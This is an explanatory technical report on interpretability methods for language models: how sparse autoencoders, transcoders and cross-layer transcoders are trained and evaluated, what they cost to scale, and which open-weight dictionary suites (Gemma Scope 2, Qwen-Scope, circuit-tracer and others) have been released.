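# Open-weight interpretability tools for sparse features and attribution graphs, and whether automated interpretability can scale to frontier models

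## Features, dictionaries and what scaling would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. Since 2023, much of the work on language models has followed one method. Researchers train a small auxiliary network, called a dictionary, to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a short list of recognisable components, called features. They then draw a graph of how the features combined to produce a particular word. Most of the public tools for this run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most capable current models, known as frontier models, are usually proprietary and far larger than the models on which researchers developed the method. Researchers do not yet know whether the method will work on frontier models, or whether AI systems can do the part of the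 work that is too large for people.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

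Each layer reads from the vector and adds its own result instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers communicate. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component added to it.

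A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens, for instance from a person's name to a later pronoun. Its feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a wider set of hidden units, applies a simple nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back down into the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the values just after the nonlinear function neurons. Feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Each network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

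Neurons seem like the natural thing to interpret because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, giving each its own role in the computation. Individual coordinates of the residual stream don't have distinct roles in this way, because an engineer could rotate all of them at once, adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Who can read the activations

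A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. They are produced in the machine's memory when the model runs, not stored in the downloaded file, so anyone who wants to record them must have the parameters (the weights) and run the model, or work with someone who does. A customer of a proprietary model sends text to a company's server and gets text back. Commercial interfaces do not expose intermediate activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF*, whereas downloadable weights allow experiments as invasive as the researcher likes.

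*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of some internals, such as the probabilities behind each token) and white-box access (activations, gradients and the freedom to retrain). Even the outside evaluators whom companies invite to test a model for dangerous capabilities often get only black-box access, which rules out dictionary learning because it needs activations in bulk. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used eight billion activation samples for a model with a single layer.

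Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the models in them with the best available at the time. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Much stronger open-weight models were available. The survey is from 2024 and the particular models have aged, but it suggests that researchers will not necessarily study a large model just because its weights are public.

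### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Interpreting a model therefore takes more than labelling each neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and these captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of that shortfall may be due to the method rather than the neurons, since short descriptions are imprecise.

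One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular blend of many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others appear faintly active too. Interference is a small problem if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. For example, few passages of text involve both Korean and HTTP requests, so those two concepts seldom interfere with each other, and the nonlinear function can filter out some of the faint noise.

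Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, a network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, at angles to one another, despite the resulting interference. The paper warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

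Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, not an established fact, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four situations that never coincide, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average prediction loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the situations never coincide. The success of dictionaries does not prove superposition either, because the same methods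 can recover interpretable features where there is none, as Barez and colleagues note. Some recent work also finds the neurons themselves easier to interpret than this line of argument assumes. The hypothesis did give researchers something definite to search for, namely directions that outnumber the neurons, with only a few active at once.

### Dictionaries and attribution graphs

That search produces a sparse dictionary. The standard kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), approximates the activations at one place in a model as a weighted sum of a few entries from a very long list. It learns the entries itself during training, which rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries. A researcher or another language model then names each entry based on the passages of text that activate it most strongly. A transcoder is similar, but it approximates a feed-forward network's output from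 its input instead of rebuilding the activations at a single point.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had a model abbreviate the name of an invented organisation. They gave it "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model continued with DAG. Its raw activations at that point are unlabelled numbers. The dictionary turns them into entries that a person can name, with separate entries for the word "Digital", being in the middle of an acronym, producing the first letter of a given word, and outputting "DAG".

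An attribution graph connects the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs as nodes. Each edge has a weight showing how much one node contributed to another on that prompt. In the acronym graph, three paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for the first letter of each word, and meet at "say DAG". Features for being in an acronym also promote this answer, through a shorter path. The graph also has error nodes, which represent whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

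The word "National" has minimal influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method leaves out that effect because the graph records what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. A graph also explains only one output token on one prompt, while a frontier model's answer may run to thousands of tokens.

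### From one layer to a production model

Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers worked out the mathematics of sparse dictionaries in the 1990s, and in 2023 two groups applied it to small language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported in September that, by automated scoring, the features were on average more interpretable than neurons. In October, Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) addressed the concern that the method might fail on models people use. It presented dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature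 in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the dictionary had been trained only on text. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used features to build attribution graphs, first for a small 18-layer model and then, with up to 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. That May, a library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let anyone draw such graphs for supported open-weight models. Its first examples came from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly two billion and one billion parameters and were very small even by 2025 standards.

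### Four senses of scaling

Whether these methods scale to frontier models depends on what has to scale. There are at least four candidates, and progress on one may not help with the others.

The most obvious obstacle to scaling is computation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, warned that a dictionary can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it explains, so the approach might require too much compute for large models. Templeton and colleagues found that, with other settings fixed, training compute grew with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Training loss fell smoothly as compute increased, so a laboratory can plan in advance how much it will need. But those dictionaries covered only one location, halfway through the model. Attribution graphs need features at every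 layer, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that training them can take significant cost and effort up front. Outsiders must also run the model themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that just running a model of 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of memory, spread over many processors.

A laboratory could do all that and still end up with a wrong explanation. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what the original model computes, and so far the match is partial. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks of their 18-layer model with their largest dictionary, the altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token half the time. They excluded cases where the original was more than 80% confident, so this figure understates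 overall agreement. Adding the errors back in makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but the altered model may still reach the same answer by a different mechanism. Only experiments on the original model can show whether it does.

Labour is another obstacle. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves nearly 12 million live ones. At one minute each, a person working full time would need about a century to name them, and they cover only one layer of a model that its maker has long since replaced. Graphs add to the work, since a single one often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. Automated interpretability uses language models to do this work: they describe a model's internal units, test the descriptions and run the experiments. Templeton and colleagues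 already had Claude 3 Opus grade how well their descriptions of features fitted the text. Barez and colleagues regard some automation as unavoidable at current model sizes, but hold that human judgement remains essential. Automation bears most directly on labour, though, and labelling features faster does not make the dictionary more faithful.

Automated interpretability also needs access to a model's activations, and this is the only one of the four obstacles that is not fundamentally technical. Charnock and colleagues list reasons why companies are reluctant to grant access, including leaked trade secrets, misuse of the access and demands on staff time, and argue that controlled interfaces and legal safeguards could deal with most of them. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier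 AI Auditing* (2026). In March 2026 the evaluation group METR piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first embedded assessment, an arrangement meant to give evaluators a view of a developer's live internal systems. Such a view need not include a model's activations. Published interpretability research also omits information that outsiders need. Templeton and colleagues did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so an outsider cannot work out how many features their largest dictionary had per model parameter, or how much larger it would have to be for a model ten times the size.

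## Training a sparse dictionary on a model's activations

To train a dictionary, a researcher first records a model's activations on a large amount of text, without changing the model. The hardest part is deciding which activations to reconstruct, how to enforce sparsity and how many features to allow. These choices determine how much compute training takes and affect which features the dictionary learns.

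### Collecting the activations

A dictionary usually covers one site in one layer. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models at three sites in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream after both. The first two sites show what a single component contributes, while the residual stream shows the running total of contributions. The depth of the layer also affects which features a dictionary can find. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, which they expected to contain many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token.

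Training a dictionary with 16 million features for GPT-4 took 40 billion tokens of text. Smaller jobs need less text, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error levelled off by 3.2 billion tokens on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers. Storage is a problem at either scale because every token produces thousands of numbers at every layer. A 2025 survey by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues puts the activations from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 130 terabytes per billion tokens.

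*CLT-Forge*, an open-source training library (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), shrank one store of saved activations from about 20 terabytes to 4 by rounding the numbers to eight bits and compressing them. The rounding adds a 12.5% error. The alternative is to discard activations after use. Zhuo and colleagues keep a rolling buffer of 163,840 tokens, take at most 512 from any one passage, and draw each training batch at random so that it mixes many texts. They also discard tokens whose activations are more than 20 times the average size, because these would destabilise training. Nearly all of them are the first token of a passage.

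### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be one recorded activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $n$ be the number of features in the dictionary, usually many times $d$. The basic SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

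The SAE first subtracts a learned baseline, $b_{pre}$, from the activation. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row of $d$ numbers per feature. Multiplying a row by the shifted activation gives a score for how strongly that feature seems to be present. The vector $b_{enc}$ raises or lowers each score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result, $z$, is a list of $n$ strengths, most of them zero. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has one column per feature, which is the feature's direction in the model's activation space. To produce the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$, the SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength, sums the results, and adds $b_{pre}$ back.

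Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average of a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

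### What the activation functions fix

Researchers want to limit the number of active features, written $L_0$. Gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. The L1 penalty is a substitute, but it makes the SAE systematically underestimate the strength of features, a bias called shrinkage. For example, if a single feature with a direction of length one should have strength 10 and $\lambda$ is 2, the loss is lowest when the SAE gives it strength 9, because the reduction adds less to the reconstruction error than it removes from the penalty.

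Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the sparsity in advance instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. However, every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a full stop or a difficult technical term. A variant called BatchTopK lets the number vary by token by keeping the $B \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, which fixes only the average. After training, a fixed threshold must replace this selection because a single prompt has no such batch.

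*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU to address a different weakness of ReLU. A feature's score is often slightly positive on unrelated text. Lowering $b_{enc}$ would remove these false activations, but it would also reduce the genuine ones by the same amount. JumpReLU instead gives each feature a learned threshold, $\theta$, and sets scores below it to zero while leaving scores above it unchanged. The loss penalises $L_0$ directly, and the method estimates how to adjust each threshold from the tokens whose scores fall close to it. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK with the same number of active features, and often slightly better. However, researchers learn the final sparsity only after training, and may have to repeat the run with a different penalty.

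Matryoshka training addresses a problem caused by training for sparsity. A comma is a punctuation mark, so an accurate description might use two features, "punctuation" and "comma". A large dictionary can use just one by building the punctuation direction into the "comma" feature. The general "punctuation" feature then splits or stops responding to some punctuation marks (feature absorption). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature for female words in a 300-feature dictionary for a small model trained on children's stories. In the 1,000-feature version, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

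Their remedy is to train several nested dictionaries at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. The last term, with weight $\alpha$, is an extra loss to keep features from dying. Because the first few features must reconstruct the input reasonably well by themselves, they tend to be general, and later ones can specialise without taking over the general features' cases. Nesting makes reconstruction slightly less accurate and training somewhat longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't ensure that a second training run will find the same features.

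### Measuring the result

Researchers usually measure a dictionary's accuracy by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.3 means the dictionary misses 30% of the variance. This measure treats all kinds of error alike, though some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

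How good a reconstruction appears depends heavily on the comparison used. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, they recovered 98.2% of the difference in prediction loss between the intact model and one with those activations set to zero. But setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. By another comparison, the altered GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

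Unexplained variance can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Some models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. About 99.9% of the variance lay along that one direction, which the dictionaries reconstructed almost perfectly, but they missed 33% of the remaining variance. Leaving out the first token of each passage solves the problem in some models. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan instead remove the direction before training and add it back to the output, which reduced the remaining error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than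 5% in the other models they tested. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary unless its makers also report how they treated outliers.

### What width and sparsity cost

A wider dictionary rebuilds activations more accurately but takes more computation to train. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates that training takes $2ND + 6PD$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $D$ the number of training tokens and $P$ the number of weights in the dictionaries. For a 7.6-billion-parameter model with about 8,000 features at each of 28 layers and 380 million tokens, this is roughly $10^{19}$ operations. Quadrupling the width only slightly more than doubles the total, because much of the computation is running the language model, which doesn't depend on the width. At larger widths the second term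 dominates. Wider dictionaries also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a GPT-4 dictionary with $n$ features needed to converge grew as about $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the width roughly triples the dictionary's share of the computation. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error with the same $k$.

Allowing more active features is an easier way to lower the error, but each token then takes more features to describe. When $k$ is close to $d$, an SAE can reconstruct any activation, even with features that mean little.

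Dead features, which have stopped activating, waste part of the dictionary's width. In the GPT-4 work, up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. The researchers reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary with two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature at first detects the same direction it writes. To bring dead features back into use, they also added an auxiliary loss that trains those features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

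### Transcoders

An SAE describes which features are active at one point in a model but not how the model computed them, which seriously limits its use for tracing circuits. If one SAE is placed before a feed-forward network and another after it, a feature in the first affects a feature in the second through thousands of nonlinear neurons. The strength of the connection between the two features therefore varies with everything else that is active.

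A transcoder replaces the feed-forward network instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on pairs: the network's input $x$ and its output $y$. The encoder has the same form as an SAE's, but the decoder's target is $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream and writes to it, with no neurons in between. With the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for a given prompt, one feature's effect on a later feature's score is linear. Along the direct path through the stream, this effect equals the first feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder column and the later feature's encoder row. This is the main reason researchers who study circuits prefer transcoders.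 An SAE is still the natural choice for someone who only wants to know what a model represents at a given layer, or who wants to adjust a concept there.

Transcoders also do well on the quality of individual features. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) recommend them over SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs. They also report that neighbouring layers of the residual stream yield very similar SAE features, so training an SAE on each one wastes compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder beat the SAE on every metric in every configuration, even though the SAE receives its target as input and the transcoder must learn the function that produces it. The test may favour the transcoder, however, because that model's feed-forward layers have exactly the mathematical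 form that a transcoder assumes.

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

Part of what a feed-forward network computes is roughly linear. The $d \times d$ matrix $W_{skip}$ can absorb that part, leaving the features to represent the rest. $W_{skip}$ is initialized to zero, so the model begins training as an ordinary transcoder. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding the matrix improves reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores.

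The benefit for circuits is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In most of their tests on GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error but not the number of features needed for a given score. They suspect that these linear connections carry errors forward from earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections concentrated influence in fewer nodes, but they show this for only one prompt.

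### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder at every layer, the same concept often turns up as a new feature in layer after layer, and graphs fill with near-duplicates. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For a model with $L$ layers, the features at layer $\ell$ have strengths $a^\ell$, and all the features up to layer $\ell$ contribute to the reconstruction there:

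$$a^\ell = \sigma(W_{enc}^\ell\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The function $\sigma$ can be JumpReLU, TopK or another sparse activation, and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder from features at layer $\ell'$ to the output at layer $\ell$. The loss sums the squared errors of all layers. Ameisen and colleagues add a penalty for each feature, which they compute by multiplying the feature's strength by the length of its decoder vectors and applying tanh. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only slightly larger for a very strong feature than for a moderately strong one, so it comes closer than L1 to counting the active features.

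Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically better. Training time rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Training one with five million features on the nine-billion-parameter version takes an estimated 3,844 hours.

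### One sparsity budget for all layers

Some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. When Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance allowed ten active features in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. Giving every layer the same number of features therefore seems inefficient. Their Cross-Layer TopK method, published in November 2026, instead keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers for each token. The score is a feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors, which measures how much the feature would write to the model in total. Lindsey and colleagues had tried a similar "global" TopK in 2025 and reported only that early results were competitive.

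| Method, with 32,768 features per layer | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The pooled method gave 12 to 14 features to most layers from 10 to 22 and, on average, fewer than one to the last layer. It reconstructed 27 layers more accurately than ordinary TopK and the last nine less accurately. BatchTopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training (27.0%), but the fixed thresholds it used afterwards were too high, especially for rare features, so fewer features activated.

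The comparison with JumpReLU is the least reliable. Lindsey and colleagues found JumpReLU the best option for CLTs on GPT-2, though it needed more tuning, and in the ByteDance runs it never reached its target of 360 active features. The comparison with ordinary TopK is more reliable because the settings were identical. In that comparison, the average error fell by only about half a percentage point while the replacement score rose by 0.04, so the pooled budget seems to help most in the layers that matter for tracing.

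Training steps also ran 2.9 times as fast. Part of the gain came from skipping the decoder weights of inactive features, which is easy when the number of active features is fixed. Ordinary TopK also fixes this number, so the gain doesn't come from sharing the budget across layers. Splitting the decoder across processors in a different way made steps 1.9 times as fast before any skipping.

Widening a dictionary improves its accuracy slowly. Between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, each doubling in width reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would require a dictionary about 76 times as wide.

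### The size of a dictionary for a 27-billion-parameter model

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs that the Qwen team trained at every layer of Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly large open-weight model with 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. Each SAE has 81,920 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream. Its encoder and decoder each have 5,120 × 81,920 weights, or about 0.42 billion.

A full CLT needs 64 encoders. Features at the first layer need 64 decoders, those at the second need 63, and so on down to one at the last layer, which makes 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 decoders. The table omits the biases, which are tiny by comparison.

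| Design | Encoders and decoders | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder at one layer | 2 | 0.84 billion |
| SAE or transcoder at all 64 layers | 128 | 54 billion |
| Full cross-layer transcoder | 2,144 | 900 billion |

The set of single-layer dictionaries is twice the size of the model, and the CLT is 33 times the size of the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the weights can be stored at 16-bit precision, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, generally needs two additional 32-bit numbers for each weight. For this CLT, that comes to about nine terabytes, or the memory of more than 110 H100s, not counting activations.

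Some shortcuts save computation but not memory. Decoding only the active features makes computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. McDougall and colleagues also shorten training by starting their multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones, skipping features that duplicate one already chosen from an earlier layer.

Reducing the number of weights makes a CLT less flexible. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, without having tried it, that all features could share one linear map between each pair of layers, instead of each having a separate decoder for every later layer. This would reduce the total for Qwen3.5-27B to about 107 billion weights. Lindsey and colleagues tested an "incremental" CLT, in which features that write to the same layer share a decoder, making it about the size of a set of per-layer transcoders. It performed no better than per-layer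 transcoders of equal size until the team added skip connections, after which it roughly matched full CLTs of equal size.

Another option is to cover fewer layers. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders, SAEs whose features can span several layers, on four layers of every Gemma 3 model. They trained full CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. A four-layer crosscoder of the same design for Qwen3.5-27B would need about 6 billion weights, but it would not cover the other 60 layers. The ByteDance CLT for Qwen3-8B has about 94 billion weights by the same arithmetic, and Zhuo and colleagues say the cost of training kept them from going larger.

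## What has been released for open-weight models and how to choose

Few groups can afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a large model, so most choose from published ones. By late 2026, researchers had released dictionaries for dozens of open-weight models. Most of these models are small, and many of the larger ones have a dictionary for only one layer, which is enough to look for a concept but not to trace how the model reached an answer.

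### Suites that cover every layer

The most complete suite is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a chat version trained further to follow instructions. For every layer of these ten models, it includes SAEs at three sites and transcoders with and without skip connections. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project and trained more than a trillion dictionary parameters.

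At four depths in each model, the suite adds wider SAEs, with up to about a million features, and copies of one dictionary trained from different random starting points. Researchers can use the copies to check whether a feature reappears in a second training run. McDougall and colleagues also penalised features for activating too often, and a strong enough penalty eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens. This should make the dictionaries easier to browse, since frequently active features scored slightly lower on interpretability.

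In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, which covers seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Qwen-Scope has an SAE for the residual stream at every layer but no transcoders. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data. The error of ByteDance's cross-layer transcoder levelled off only at 3.2 billion tokens, though single-layer dictionaries may need fewer. Each mixture-of-experts model has a narrow SAE with 50 active features per token and one four times as wide with 100. Because width and sparsity change together, comparing these SAEs can't separate their effects.

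For tracing circuits, the main alternative to Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of transcoders built for circuit-tracer, an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues also trained CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and, in two sizes, for Gemma 2 2B. The library's documentation now also lists a CLT for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

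### Single layers and community suites

In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B that covers only layer 50 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The company also released an SAE for layer 37 of DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In November 2025 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, added Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B SAE and Andy Arditi's BatchTopK SAEs for gpt-oss-20b. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists middle-layer SAEs for several other models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B.

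Individual developers have begun to cover newer models, often at every layer. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, each with 43,008 features. The release labels only 50 features per layer, about 0.1% of the total, so users would have to label the rest. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B and supplies the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B.

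The text that SAEs are trained on can matter as much as the number of layers they cover. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a recent model, but its developer trained each SAE only on code, using 110 million tokens. An earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstructs the model's reasoning text better than the final one. The suite may suit studies of how the model writes programs, but it is a poor choice for studying how the model refuses requests.

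| Model | Layers | Dictionary | Features | Date and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | All | SAEs at three sites; transcoders | 16k and 262k; up to 1M at four layers | December 2025; CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B, base and chat | All | CLT | 262k and 524k | December 2025; CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | All | Residual-stream SAE | 33k to 131k | April 2026; Qwen's own licence |
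| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | All | Transcoder | – | 2025 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | CLT | 426k and 2.5M | August 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All | CLT | 524k | August 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b | All | CLT | 131k | By 2026 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | BatchTopK SAE | – | By November 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat | Layer 50 | Residual-stream SAE | – | January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Layer 37 | SAE | – | April 2025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | All | TopK SAE | 43k | 2026 |
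| Gemma 4 E2B | All | TopK SAE | 49k | 2026 |
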